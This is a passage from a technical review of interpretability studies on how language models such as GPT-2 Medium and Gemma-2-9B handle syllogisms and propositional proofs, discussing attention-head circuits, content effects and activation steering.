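Starting the first premise with B raises accuracy in all four pairs, and on Datisi it nearly doubles it. The circuit suggests a reason, though this is an inference from the table and not something that Kim and colleagues tested. In "Some B are A", the words "A are" never occur, so the long-induction heads have nothing to match and the pull towards B should be weaker. (The match is looser in Ferio and Festino, where the prompt ends in "not".)

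The order of the second premise matters for a different reason: if C comes before the second B, head 11.10 cannot write its signal against B at C. This loss should do most harm when the long-induction heads promote B, which would explain why Celarent loses so much when its second premise is reversed, and why Ferison and Disamis lose nothing. All four forms with a first premise in the order A–B and a second in the order C–B have low accuracies, from 0.04 to 0.24.

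A preference for the last letter in the premises would also explain the model's result on Cesare, which ends with B. But Dimaris also ends with B, and the model gets 68% of those prompts right.

If this reading is correct, the four successful forms share less than "the same circuit" implies. Datisi, Disamis and Dimaris contain no earlier "A are" for the long-induction heads to match, and in Dimaris head 11.10 cannot play its usual role at C. Only Barbara meets the conditions for all four phases. The ablation tests treat the circuit's heads as one set, so a form can pass both tests even if some of the heads contribute nothing to it. Patching the heads one at a time would show which ones contribute to each form, but the study ran only the ablation series on the additional forms.

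*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) found that people and language models other than GPT-2 are also sensitive to term order, even where it is logically irrelevant. Psychologists call this the figural effect. The direction of the effect can differ between models. In *Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and a second model generally did best on forms with Barbara's term order and worst on forms with Dimaris's, as people do. GPT-2 Medium averages 0.47 on the first group and 0.48 on the second. The 2026 study asked models to judge a finished conclusion rather than continue an opening phrase, so part of GPT-2 Medium's pattern may come from the completion format.

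### Negation

Term order cannot explain all the failures. Four pairs of forms keep the terms in place and differ in whether the argument is negative, and accuracy is lower on the negative form each time:

- Barbara 0.67, Celarent 0.59
- Darii 0.43, Ferio 0.18
- Datisi 0.84, Ferison 0.53
- Disamis 0.68, Bocardo 0.22

The smallest drop is from Barbara to Celarent, where the prompt still ends in "are". Prompts for the other three negative forms end in "not". Kim and colleagues identified the mover heads by the information they carry to a final "are", and those heads may work less well when the prompt ends in a different word. This too is a guess based on the accuracies.

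Research on negation makes it plausible that negative forms need additional heads. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traced GPT-2 small's sensitivity to negation to a small set of attention heads, including head 5.11. Ablating these heads made the model much less sensitive to negation on the study's main data but moved the measure in the opposite direction on a second data set. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes how models produce correct predictions by both building a representation of the negated concept and suppressing the original one. It also found shortcuts in attention that work against both processes.

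A circuit found on "All A are B. All B are C" could easily miss such heads, because no prompt in that experiment contained a negation. That would fit the failure of the sufficiency test on all ten negative forms, though how well again depends on which prompts the ablation averages covered. If Kim and colleagues averaged over prompts of the same form, the averages would still carry the information that the sentence contains "no". The missing heads would then have to process particular letters differently in a negative sentence.

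### Other sizes of GPT-2

Kim and colleagues expected the core mechanism to recur in all four sizes of GPT-2, which were trained on the same data. They repeated the patching experiments on the small, large and XL models and found similar signs of suppression and a similar flow of information between positions. But GPT-2 small gave reversed results when they replaced all the terms and patched the residual stream, which they attribute to the model's low accuracy on the task.

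GPT-2 XL does worse than the smaller GPT-2 models on syllogisms with letters but better on those with real words. Kim and colleagues plot these accuracies without giving the numbers. The contributions of individual heads also become harder to separate as the models grow. They suggest that world knowledge interferes more in larger models.

That explanation is possible but not very well supported. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads and GPT-2 Medium has 384, so one would expect a task to spread over more heads in XL. The drop in accuracy was on prompts made of single letters, where world knowledge has little relevance. A decline in one model on 90 prompts may have no deeper cause.

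### Pythia, Llama and Qwen

Models trained on different data are a harder test. Kim and colleagues examined four Pythia models (70 million to 1 billion parameters), Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, two Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba (0.5 and 1.5 billion) and a version of GPT-2 Medium further trained for critical thinking. The last started from GPT-2 Medium's weights, so finding the same heads in it would not be very surprising. The paper does not report this model's accuracy.

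They sort the models into three groups. In the erratic group, the patching results form no clear pattern. In the compatible group, they resemble those of GPT-2 Medium. The variant group also shows suppression, but the Qwen2.5 models apply it at a different point from GPT-2 Medium, where head 11.10 acts at C. They may still use the same strategy, because GPT-2 Medium also lowers B from the final "are" through head 19.1, and another model could rely only on suppression from that position.

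How much the grouping shows depends on which experiments lie behind it.

| Test | GPT-2 Medium | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Patching single heads after changing the second B | Yes | Yes |
| Patching the residual stream under both corruptions | Yes | Yes |
| Reading a suppression head's effect on letters from its weights | Yes | Yes, for a head chosen by hand |
| Path patching into the suppression head | Yes | No |
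| Selecting mover heads by a numerical threshold | Yes | No |
| Ablating the circuit, and everything outside it | Yes | No |

In each new model, Kim and colleagues picked the most likely suppression head by its patching score and its place in the overall pattern, then examined its weights. If the weights show that the head suppresses whichever letter it attends to, that is evidence for their choice, because the patching scores don't guarantee this behavior. But they chose by hand from many heads, so they may have picked the one that best fit what they expected. A suppression head is also only one part of the circuit. Without path patching or ablation, nobody knows whether it receives its information from induction heads, whether later heads use its output, or how much the model's answer depends on any of this.

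The standard for compatibility is loose enough to include Pythia-1B, which gives the correct answer the higher logit in only 30% of letter-syllogism prompts. Patching scores can hide such a failure because they measure how much of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs a patch recovers. Suppose one model has a logit difference of +3 on the clean prompt and +1 on the corrupted one, while another has −1 and −3. A patch that raises the corrupted run's difference by 1 scores 0.5 in both. The two models could have identical patching maps even though the first gives C the higher logit and the second gives it to B.

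Pythia-1B may well contain a working suppression mechanism, similar to GPT-2 Medium's, that is too weak to overcome the pull towards B. "Compatible" means that some components respond to the corruptions in a similar way at similar positions. This is a good reason to run the full tests on these models, but it can't replace them. Different heads can carry out the same algorithm in different models, so each model would need its own list of heads and its own ablation.

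Llama-3.2-1B would be the obvious place to start because it scored 1.00 on the completion task. That score doesn't show that it has mastered syllogisms, since the task contains only valid arguments and compares only two candidate answers, so a model can pass it without being able to recognise an invalid argument. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on whether the conclusions of 160 syllogisms followed from their premises. A little over half of the conclusions did not. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the chat version of the same model, was right 51.9% of the time, which is close to chance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 99.6% of the time.

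Zang and colleagues show that a test with only valid arguments can be misleading. They gave models all 24 forms that are valid in traditional logic, nine of which are invalid in modern logic. The small model Qwen3-0.6B accepted every English example, which scores 100% by traditional standards and 62.5% by modern ones. A program that always answered yes would get the same scores. GPT-5 accepted every example of the 15 unconditionally valid forms and rejected every example of the other nine. Kim and colleagues looked for the syllogism circuit only in models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, so their results provide little evidence about how a model like GPT-5 distinguishes the two groups.

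## How pretraining knowledge interferes with the syllogism circuit

Kim and colleagues found their circuit using single letters, which have little real-world meaning. Most arguments are about things a model has read about, so what it learned in pretraining can contaminate the result in two ways. World knowledge may interfere while the model processes an argument, for example by making a false conclusion less likely even though the premises imply it. The model would then have a real mechanism for inference that works less well on some topics. Or the model may have read the wording so often that it completes the argument as a familiar phrase and ignores the premises, in which case the experiment would not have found inference at all.

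### Familiar letters and familiar templates

Kim and colleagues drew their letters at random so that alphabetical order would not give away the answer. About 22% of random triples still contain a pair of neighbouring letters, so the study's 15 triples should include about three of these. Using all six orderings cancels any preference these pairs create out of the average logit difference, but the preference can still change the model's answer on a single prompt.

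Reordering the letters can't rule out a memorised template, because the template is the same in every prompt. Kim and colleagues chose this form, Barbara, partly because it is common in everyday language and probably appears in the training data. Still, two results count against memorised wording as the main explanation. The circuit stayed necessary and sufficient when "All ... are" became "Each ... is". GPT-2 Medium also did better on Datisi, which begins "Some B are A", than on Barbara, which must be the more familiar form.

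### The letter circuit on real words

When a syllogism uses real words, its phrases may have appeared in the pretraining data, as with "all men are mortal". Kim and colleagues built two sets of 90 Barbara syllogisms from GenericsKB, a database of general statements such as "dogs are animals". They chained statements that shared a term and kept only words that form a single token. GPT-4 then sorted the arguments by whether all the premises were true, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

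- True premises (belief-consistent): All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are *mortal*.
- False premises (belief-inconsistent): All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are *blond*.

The letter circuit was necessary on both sets but sufficient only on the first. With false premises, restoring the circuit's heads raised the logit difference, but not to the full model's level. Kim and colleagues suggest that attention heads outside the circuit encode beliefs and affect the answer.

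The failed test shows that other heads matter on these prompts, but those heads don't necessarily encode beliefs. Some may process ordinary words, which the letter experiment didn't require. The true-premise and false-premise sets both use ordinary words, so the contrast between them makes beliefs a more plausible explanation. However, the sets don't use the same words. The true-premise set has 70 different middle terms and the false-premise set has 35, so a few words such as "people" may have a large influence on the false-premise result.

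The two sets are also not exact opposites. In the first example, both candidate answers are true of men, so knowledge doesn't clearly favour "mortal" over "humans". In the second, knowledge favours the wrong answer, "people". Many of the false premises are also probably exaggerations, since every premise started as a statement rated true in the database. For example, some people are blond, and the premise is false only because of the word "all". A set with premises like "all dogs are cats" might show stronger interference.

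Results from other models don't show a consistent penalty for false premises. This is how often five of them scored the right answer above the middle term:

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Pythia-1B | 30% | 31% | 43% |
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% |

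The Llama and Qwen models do worse when the premises are false, as one would expect if beliefs interfere, but both Pythia models do better. Pythia-410M loses about half its accuracy when words replace letters, whether or not the premises are true, so its main difficulty seems to be with words in general.

### Changing a subject that shouldn't matter

Kim and colleagues tested interference more directly by changing the subject of the syllogism. In "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are", "mortal" still follows if "men" is replaced with any other subject, so a model that used only the form of the argument should show the same logit difference after the change. With words, the difference fell by 0.66 ± 1.27 on average, and with letters by 0.00 ± 0.64.

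The paper describes the change for words as 299.96% of the baseline, a figure that is large mainly because the baseline is small. If the change of 0.66 is three times the original difference, that difference was only about 0.22, which makes the right answer about 1.25 times as probable as the middle term. After the change, the average difference is about −0.44, which favors the middle term.

On average, then, the original subjects helped the model reach the right answer. The association between a subject and its predicate, as between "men" and "mortal", may account for most of the model's preference for that answer. Kim and colleagues write that pretraining knowledge corrupts the circuit, but this result looks more like the familiar-phrase problem than like interference with a sound inference. Good performance on true premises is therefore weak evidence that the model has used those premises.

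The effect also varied widely across prompts. If 1.27 is a standard deviation and the effects are roughly normally distributed, changing the subject raised the logit difference on about three prompts in ten. With 90 prompts, the standard error of the average would be about 0.13, so the average drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the average combines prompts where the subject helped a lot, made little difference, or hurt.

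Comparing the word and letter averages is not entirely fair, because the balanced design pushes the letter average towards zero. Suppose the subject A raises the logit of C by 0.5. When C is the right answer, replacing A lowers the logit difference by 0.5. In the partner prompt, which swaps B and C, C is the middle term, so replacing A raises the difference by 0.5. The two changes cancel however strong the association is. The word sets have no such partners, because swapping "humans" and "mortal" would not leave a sensible argument. It is therefore better to compare the spreads, and by that measure the model is about twice as sensitive to the subject with words as with letters.

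Neither number shows which heads are responsible. One could look for them by patching individual heads after changing the subject, then check whether removing the heads that carry the effect makes the letter circuit sufficient on false premises.

### Content effects in people and models

Psychologists studied this kind of interference long before language models existed. Their usual task is to judge a finished argument instead of completing one, as in this invalid example:

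> All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers.

The syllogism "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow, since the premises would also hold if roses were trees. In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in models including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. All of them judged syllogisms more accurately when the argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion. Like people, they tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable, and most were more responsive to the logic when the conclusion was not believable.

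Newer measurements vary widely between models. Poddar and colleagues measured how much more accurate models were on arguments where logic and belief agree than on arguments where they conflict. Twelve of their 14 models had a positive gap, and the average was 10.8 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap, 46.9 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B had gaps below 1 point. Those two models answered more than 99% of all items correctly, which leaves almost no room for a content effect.

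The large gaps are harder to interpret because the study counts conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief supposedly agree are invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A program that always answered "incorrect" would therefore show a gap of about 52 points without having any beliefs. Llama 3.2 3B comes close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B accepted 93% of them and has a gap of −13.7 points. Much of the variation between weaker models may therefore reflect a general tendency to answer "correct" or "incorrect".

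*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on separating form from content, found that the small model Qwen3 4B still shows a high content effect. It also warns that the competition's score is so sensitive on a small sample that it can over-penalise accurate systems with little bias. *DERELAB* (2026) studied a related bias in how models revise beliefs after receiving contrary evidence. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, and letting Qwen3-32B think at length before answering suppressed it.

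### How models represent validity and plausibility

A content effect might arise because a model represents "this argument is valid" and "this statement is true" in similar ways. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested this idea in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, using ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their 1,280 syllogisms cover all 64 combinations of premises, filled with ten sets of related terms such as labradors, dogs and canines. They count a conclusion as plausible if it is true in the real world.

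Two of the models, answering directly, had these accuracies:

| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100% | 97% |
| Valid | Implausible | 61% | 61% |
| Invalid | Plausible | 68% | 91% |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98% | 97% |

To summarise such results, Bertolazzi and colleagues average the advantage that plausibility gives on valid arguments and the advantage that implausibility gives on invalid ones:

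$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{\text{valid, plaus.}} - A_{\text{valid, implaus.}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, implaus.}} - A_{\text{invalid, plaus.}})\big].$$

Here $A$ is accuracy. A score of 0 means plausibility makes no difference on balance, and 1 means it completely determines the answer. Qwen2.5-32B scores 0.348 and Qwen3-14B scores 0.213. The measure treats valid and invalid arguments separately, so a model that labeled every argument invalid would score 0.

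The researchers then looked for each concept in the residual stream at the last token before the answer. For validity, they took the average activation over arguments that the model called valid and subtracted the average over those it called invalid:

$$v_{\text{validity}} = \mu_{\text{valid}} - \mu_{\text{invalid}} .$$

They found a plausibility vector in the same way, using single statements that the model called true or false. To test whether a vector controls the answer, they used steering, adding the vector to the residual stream when the model was about to give the negative answer and subtracting it when the model was about to give the positive one. Each vector flipped nearly all the answers on its own task when applied in late layers, but almost none in early layers.

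The validity and plausibility vectors point in fairly similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For these two vectors, it was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models, averaged over the layers where steering worked well. A similarity of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, so the two concepts overlap only partly. The validity vector had a similarity of only about 0.1 with a vector for whether one term is broader than another, and a slightly negative similarity with a vector for harmlessness.

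Steering also worked across tasks. Adding the plausibility vector made models call arguments valid that they had called invalid, and adding the validity vector made them call false statements true. In nine of the ten models, adding such a vector flipped more than 75% of the answers in at least one layer, while in Qwen3-4B it flipped about 50%.

This is causal evidence that the vectors share a component that affects both kinds of judgement, but that component may be broader than plausibility. "Valid" and "true" are both words of approval, and the vectors come from the point just before the model outputs one of them. A general direction for approving a statement could produce the same results. The controls don't rule this out, because "harmless" and "broader term" don't express approval in the same sense. Judging whether a sentence is grammatical would be a better control task.

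The way the vectors are made is also partly circular. Bertolazzi and colleagues sort arguments by the model's own answers, and a biased model is more likely to label an argument valid when its conclusion is plausible. The accuracies for Qwen2.5-32B imply that about 67% of the test arguments it labeled valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it labeled invalid. Any difference between these groups will therefore partly reflect plausibility, which by itself would make the vectors more similar in more biased models.

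This matters for the study's finding that similarity predicts the size of the content effect, because part of that relationship may hold by construction. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity went with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (p = 0.017).

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, helps separate these explanations. It cut the content effect to about 0.1 in Qwen2.5-32B and below 0.02 in Qwen3-14B, so the bias can no longer make the groups differ much in plausibility. Yet the vectors were about as similar as before across the ten models, so the overlap is not just a product of biased sorting. The overlap also can't be enough to cause a content effect, since it remained when the effect had almost gone. It may make a model vulnerable to plausibility when the model has to answer immediately,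 the condition in which Kim and colleagues studied their circuit.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises, but they did not test this. Kim and colleagues suspect that certain heads encode beliefs. Bertolazzi and colleagues studied the residual stream as a whole, so their results don't show whether those heads write the plausibility vector.

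### Steering models away from plausibility

If plausibility affects the answer through a particular direction, one can try to counteract that effect while the model runs. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations over all the validity prompts, subtracted the average over all the plausibility prompts, and added 1.5 times the difference to one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended much less on whether the conclusion was plausible.

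For Qwen3-14B, the paper reports that the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%. Its main table gives the same 96.70% accuracy for chain-of-thought prompting without steering. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error, so the accuracy gain needs checking.

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, used a vector of a different kind. They subtracted the average activation on arguments that a model got wrong from the average on those it got right, and added a multiple of the result:

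$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v .$$

They chose the multiplier $\alpha$ separately for each model. Their measure of content effect is in percentage points and also counts differences between valid and invalid arguments, so its values can't be compared with those of Bertolazzi and colleagues. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 73.6% and the content effect fell from 44.0 to 6.4. In Gemma 2 9B, the content effect fell from 8.5 to 1.9 and accuracy fell slightly.

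A fixed multiplier did nothing for Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B. In these models a negative $\alpha$ made judgements of valid arguments more accurate, and a positive one did the same for invalid arguments. Valentino and colleagues therefore set the sign separately for each argument, using a method called K-CAST:

1. Store the model's activations for a set of training arguments, each labelled valid or invalid.
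2. For a new argument, find the stored activations closest to its own.
3. Take a majority vote of their labels.
4. Choose the sign of $\alpha$ that favours the winning label.

In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6% and the content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.0. In Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy stayed at 85.3% and the content effect fell from 7.1 to 5.2.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed vector with a small trained network called an Abstractor. The Abstractor takes the model's activation on a worded argument ("All flowers need water ...") and predicts an activation like those the model has on an abstract one ("All X need Y ..."). A first pass through the model provides the Abstractor's input. During a second pass, the method blends the predicted activation into several middle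 layers, more strongly towards the end of the prompt.

Maraia and colleagues compute a score by multiplying accuracy by one minus the accuracy gap between arguments where logic and belief agree and those where they conflict. On English arguments, the average score over six models rose from 58.1 to 97.0, and Mistral-7B's score rose from 30.2 to 96.1. Fine-tuning the models' weights did about as well, at 95.9.

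The benefits of steering don't always carry over to other tasks. Valentino and colleagues tried their fixed vectors on ProntoQA, which requires deductions from several premises. Two models gained three to four points, but Gemma 2 9B fell from 62.2% to 52.2%. None of the three improved on Rulebreakers, which tests whether models notice when a formal rule's conclusion conflicts with the facts. Maraia and colleagues found that steering harmed answers to factual questions more than answers to reasoning questions. This makes sense because the method suppresses content, and it is a good reason to switch steering off for tasks that depend on facts.

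### Is there a content-free mechanism underneath?

The high accuracy with K-CAST shows that the activations contain enough information to tell most valid arguments from invalid ones. It doesn't show that the unsteered model has a mechanism that uses this information, because the majority vote is itself a classifier of validity, trained on labelled examples, and steering pushes the model towards the classifier's prediction. The K-CAST results therefore don't support the conclusion that the models could judge form all along and that plausibility only interfered.

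The Abstractors have a similar problem. Training pulls each prediction towards an abstract argument with the same validity and away from one with the opposite validity, and it uses only abstract arguments that the model judged correctly. The network can therefore learn to classify arguments as well as to remove their content. In English, all six steered models were 4% to 17% more accurate, in relative terms, than the same models were on abstract arguments without steering. If steering only removed content, it should not raise accuracy much above the level on abstract arguments, so some of the gain probably comes from the training labels.

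Transfer between languages is better evidence that the Abstractors learned something general. Maraia and colleagues trained them only on English, yet the average score rose from 47.8 to 85.6 in six widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Memorising English words could not produce these gains. But the other languages used translations of the same kinds of syllogism, so the result suggests a shared representation of these argument forms and not necessarily a general ability to infer.

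The single vector that Bertolazzi and colleagues used is the most informative case. It is the same for every argument, so it carries no information about which ones are valid, and the model itself must have distinguished valid from invalid arguments after steering. Its ability to do so is far from perfect, since Qwen2.5-32B was still wrong on nearly a fifth of the arguments.

A low content effect is also weak evidence of how a system reaches its answers. One entry in the 2026 SemEval language-processing competition, by Fu, He and colleagues (2026), scored a perfect 100 on the main English task. It used a program and a language model to extract each argument's form, then looked that form up in a table of the 24 traditionally valid forms. Because the lookup determines validity, the score is not evidence that the language model itself reasons independently of content.

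Combining steering with the circuit tests would give better evidence. One could steer GPT-2 Medium on the false-premise syllogisms, without using validity labels, and then check whether the letter circuit becomes sufficient. If it did, the circuit was probably already working before steering, but other heads were overriding it. If accuracy improved but the circuit was still insufficient, the steered model would be relying on something else.

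## The propositional circuit in Gemma-2-9B

GPT-2 Medium could have completed its syllogisms by ruling out repeated letters. *A Implies B*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, uses a propositional problem on which that shortcut fails. It mainly studies Google's Gemma-2-9B, which has about 25 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Medium. The study traces the model's answer to 13 attention heads in four families, which find the relevant rule, pass it on, select a fact and produce a letter. The evidence that these heads find and pass on the right rule is strong, but the evidence on how the model uses the facts is weaker, because the main measurement hardly depends on them.

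### Why the first letter is the hard part

In the running example, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". A and D are true, B is false, and the question is about C. The proof should begin with "A is true", so the model has to choose A before writing anything. D is irrelevant because C is the conclusion of the first rule, which uses only A and B. Of these, only A is true, and one true input is enough for "or".

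A model that named any true letter without using the rules would have to guess between A and D, and one that found the rule without using the facts would have to guess between A and B. Either would be right about half the time. Once the model has written "A", the rest of the proof is easier because most of it can be copied from the prompt.

If A and B are both false, the right value for C is "undetermined". The rule guarantees C when A or B is true, but C could be true for another reason. For example, rain or snow makes a street wet, but a street can be wet on a dry day because someone has washed it. Concluding that C is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

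With "and" in place of "or", a single false input is enough to leave C undetermined, and the shortest proof cites that input. The full set of cases looks like this:

| Rule in question | Facts | First letter of the proof | Value of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| D implies E | D true | D | True |
| D implies E | D false | D | Undetermined |
| A or B implies C | Both true | A or B | True |
| A or B implies C | A true, B false | A | True |
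| A or B implies C | Both false | A, followed by B | Undetermined |
| A and B implies C | Both true | A, followed by B | True |
| A and B implies C | A true, B false | B | Undetermined |
| A and B implies C | Both false | A or B | Undetermined |

For Gemma-2-9B, the researchers used only the "or" version with one true and one false input, and always made D true. Patching needs exactly one correct letter per prompt, and several of the other cases allow two. The model was also less accurate on the "and" version.

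These restrictions make the problem easier because the right first letter is always a true premise of the rule in question, so the model doesn't have to distinguish "or" from "and". It also never has to answer "undetermined". The circuit therefore can't show how Gemma-2-9B handles logical operators in general.

### The prompts and the model's accuracy

Each prompt starts with four solved problems, two for each kind of rule, in random order, to show the model what a short proof looks like. The new problem follows and ends with "Answer:", so the model predicts the first letter of the proof at the colon. The researchers draw five different letters at random for each problem, so alphabetical order doesn't help the model.

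Keeping D true prevents a shortcut. If D were false, A would be the only true letter in the example, and the model could output A without using the question.

Gemma-2-9B got about 83% of the "or" problems right. Guessing at either step would give about 50%, so the model must usually use both the rules and the facts. A circuit that completely explained the model's behaviour would also have to explain its errors.

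### Changing one letter in the question

In the main intervention, a noising experiment, the researchers changed the question to ask about E instead of C, so that the proof should begin with D. This one-letter change alters every step of the solution but leaves the rules and facts the same. When they patched the heads one at a time from the E prompt into the C prompt, a small set had large effects on the model's preference between A and D. They also ran the experiment in the opposite direction.

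Most MLPs scored below 0.1, where 1 is the full effect of changing the question. The exception was the first-layer MLP, which the researchers regard as part of the model's encoding of each token. Its high score is unsurprising, because replacing its output at the changed letter is close to replacing the letter itself. The low scores elsewhere mean that no single later MLP has much influence on which rule the model uses, but Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so the later MLPs could still have a large combined effect.

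Gemma-2-9B processes text from left to right, so its activations are identical in the two prompts until the letter that changes. Copying an activation from an earlier position therefore has no effect, and the intervention can only detect heads that act at the changed letter or later.

### The four families of heads

To find out what the important heads do, the researchers patched the heads' queries, keys and values separately and looked at where the heads attend. The letter that the question asks about is called the question letter here, to avoid confusion with a head's query vector.

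| Family | Heads | Where they act | Main target of the example head | Part that matters when patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | **(19,11)**, (21,7), (22,5), (23,12) | Question letter | Conclusion of the right rule, over 85% | Query |
| Rule-moving | (20,7), **(23,6)**, (24,15) | Final colon | Question letter, about 50% | Value |
| Fact-processing | (24,5), (25,7), (26,0), **(26,12)** | Final colon | Sentence with the right fact, about 60% | Query |
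| Decision | (28,12), **(30,9)** | Final colon | Right letter in the facts, about 80% | Query |

The percentages are for the heads in bold and are shares of the attention each head gives to the new problem, excluding the solved examples. The new problem has roughly 40 tokens, so evenly spread attention would give each token about 2.5%.

Head (19,11), a rule-locating head, attends from the C in the question to the C in "A or B implies C". Its query determines which rule it locates. When this query is replaced with the one from the prompt that asks about E, the head attends to E instead and retrieves information about "D implies E".

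In this template, C appears once in the rules, once in the question and never in the facts, so the head could always find the right rule by attending to the previous occurrence of the same letter, much as the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit do. Letter matching would still be a legitimate way to look up a rule, but it might fail on a problem such as "A or B implies C. C implies E", where C appears in both rules.

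The four solved examples make the 85% figure harder to interpret. If each example has five letters drawn at random from 26, a given letter has about a 57% chance of appearing in at least one of them. A head that simply matched letters might also attend to those occurrences, which the reported percentage does not include.

Head (23,6) is a rule-moving head. It carries information from the question letter to the colon, where the model has to produce its answer. It gives the question letter about five times as much attention as to any other token in the new problem. Patching its value matters, but patching its query or key has little effect, because the head attends to the same position whichever letter is there and only the information it picks up changes.

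**Fact-processing heads.** Head (26,12) attends from the colon to the sentence that states the right fact, which is "A is true" here and "D is true" in the E prompt. The facts are the same in both prompts, so the head must select a different sentence because its query has changed. That change most likely comes from the rule information that the rule-moving heads have brought to the colon.

**Decision heads.** Head (30,9) concentrates its attention on one letter in the facts, the A that begins the proof. It also depends on its query, which by then can reflect both the rule and the fact. The researchers conclude that the head has located the answer.

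The figure for head (30,9) comes from problems that the model solves correctly. On those problems, the head could attend to the correct letter merely because it reflects a choice that other heads have already made. If the head determines the answer, it should attend to the wrong letter when the model answers incorrectly, so measuring its attention on those problems would be a useful check.

The order of the families is only approximate. Head (20,7) is in the rule-moving family but comes before three of the four rule-locating heads, so it can pass on information from only one of them, (19,11). Head (24,5) processes facts in the same layer where (24,15) moves the rule, so neither can use the other's output. These families overlap between layers 19 and 26, and the decision heads follow in layers 28 and 30.

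Much of this account relies on attention patterns, and researchers dispute whether these are good evidence of a head's function. Patching queries and values separately supports the account, but it reveals more about what makes a head change its behaviour than about what the head writes into the residual stream. Kim and colleagues studied what GPT-2 Medium's head 11.10 writes by multiplying out its weights, and found that the head lowers the score of the letter it attends to. A similar test of head (30,9) could show whether it raises the score of the letter it attends to.

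### Swapping the rules and swapping the facts

The researchers also checked the roles by changing the prompt in two other ways. Both changes test keys, whereas changing the question could not test the keys for the rules and facts.

The first change swaps the order of the two rules, which leaves A as the right answer. The researchers patch only the keys in the rules section, so a head that relies on those keys should retrieve the wrong rule.

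In the example, if full stops count as tokens, C is the fifth token and E is the ninth in the original order. The swap moves C to ninth place, so the patched key for C lands on the token E, and the head picks up information about "D implies E". The swap works less neatly when the rule containing C originally comes second. The key for C then moves from ninth place to fifth, where the original prompt has the A of the same rule.

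The right answer doesn't change, so the test can't measure a shift towards a new one. It instead uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right letter. The loss should rise most when the researchers patch the keys of the rule-locating heads.

The second change swaps the truth values of A and B, so that A is false and B is true. The question is still about C, but the proof should now begin with B. This gives separate predictions for the two families that attend to facts:

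- Fact-processing heads should depend on their keys in the facts section, because the keys there carry the truth values that guide their attention.
- Decision heads should depend little on those keys. Their queries at the colon should matter instead, since by then other heads have already used the truth values.

*A Implies B* reports that these tests support the proposed roles. The size of the effect is clearest in Mistral-7B, where patching one shared set of fact-processing keys scored 0.34 and no other keys in the facts section scored nearly as high. This score is about a third of the way from A to B, so these keys influence the answer but don't determine it alone.

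The swapped facts are important evidence for distinguishing the last two families. Head (26,12) attends to the correct sentence and head (30,9) to the correct letter within the facts, so their attention patterns look quite similar. They differ in whether they respond directly to the truth values.

Key patching can't isolate a single head in Gemma-2-9B, because pairs of heads share their keys. Patching the keys of head (19,11) also changes the behaviour of its partner, which is not in the circuit. If the partner influenced the model's answer, the effect measured for (19,11) would include the partner's.

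### Letting only thirteen heads respond

The researchers ran their sufficiency test on all 13 heads together. They let these heads respond to the C prompt at the positions where they act, froze all other heads at their values from the E prompt, and divided the logit difference between A and D by that of the untouched model. A perfect circuit would score 1, and the empty circuit scores −1.0.

The 13 heads, out of 672 in Gemma-2-9B, reach 0.94, or 94% of the normal logit difference. The researchers then removed one family at a time by freezing it along with the rest of the model. Because the scale starts at −1, the last column below also gives each result as a share of the distance from −1 to 1.

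| Heads free to respond | Ratio | Share of the distance from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0% |
| All 13 | 0.94 | 97% |
| All except rule-locating | −0.97 | 1.5% |
| All except rule-moving | −0.40 | 30% |
| All except fact-processing | 0.17 | 58.5% |
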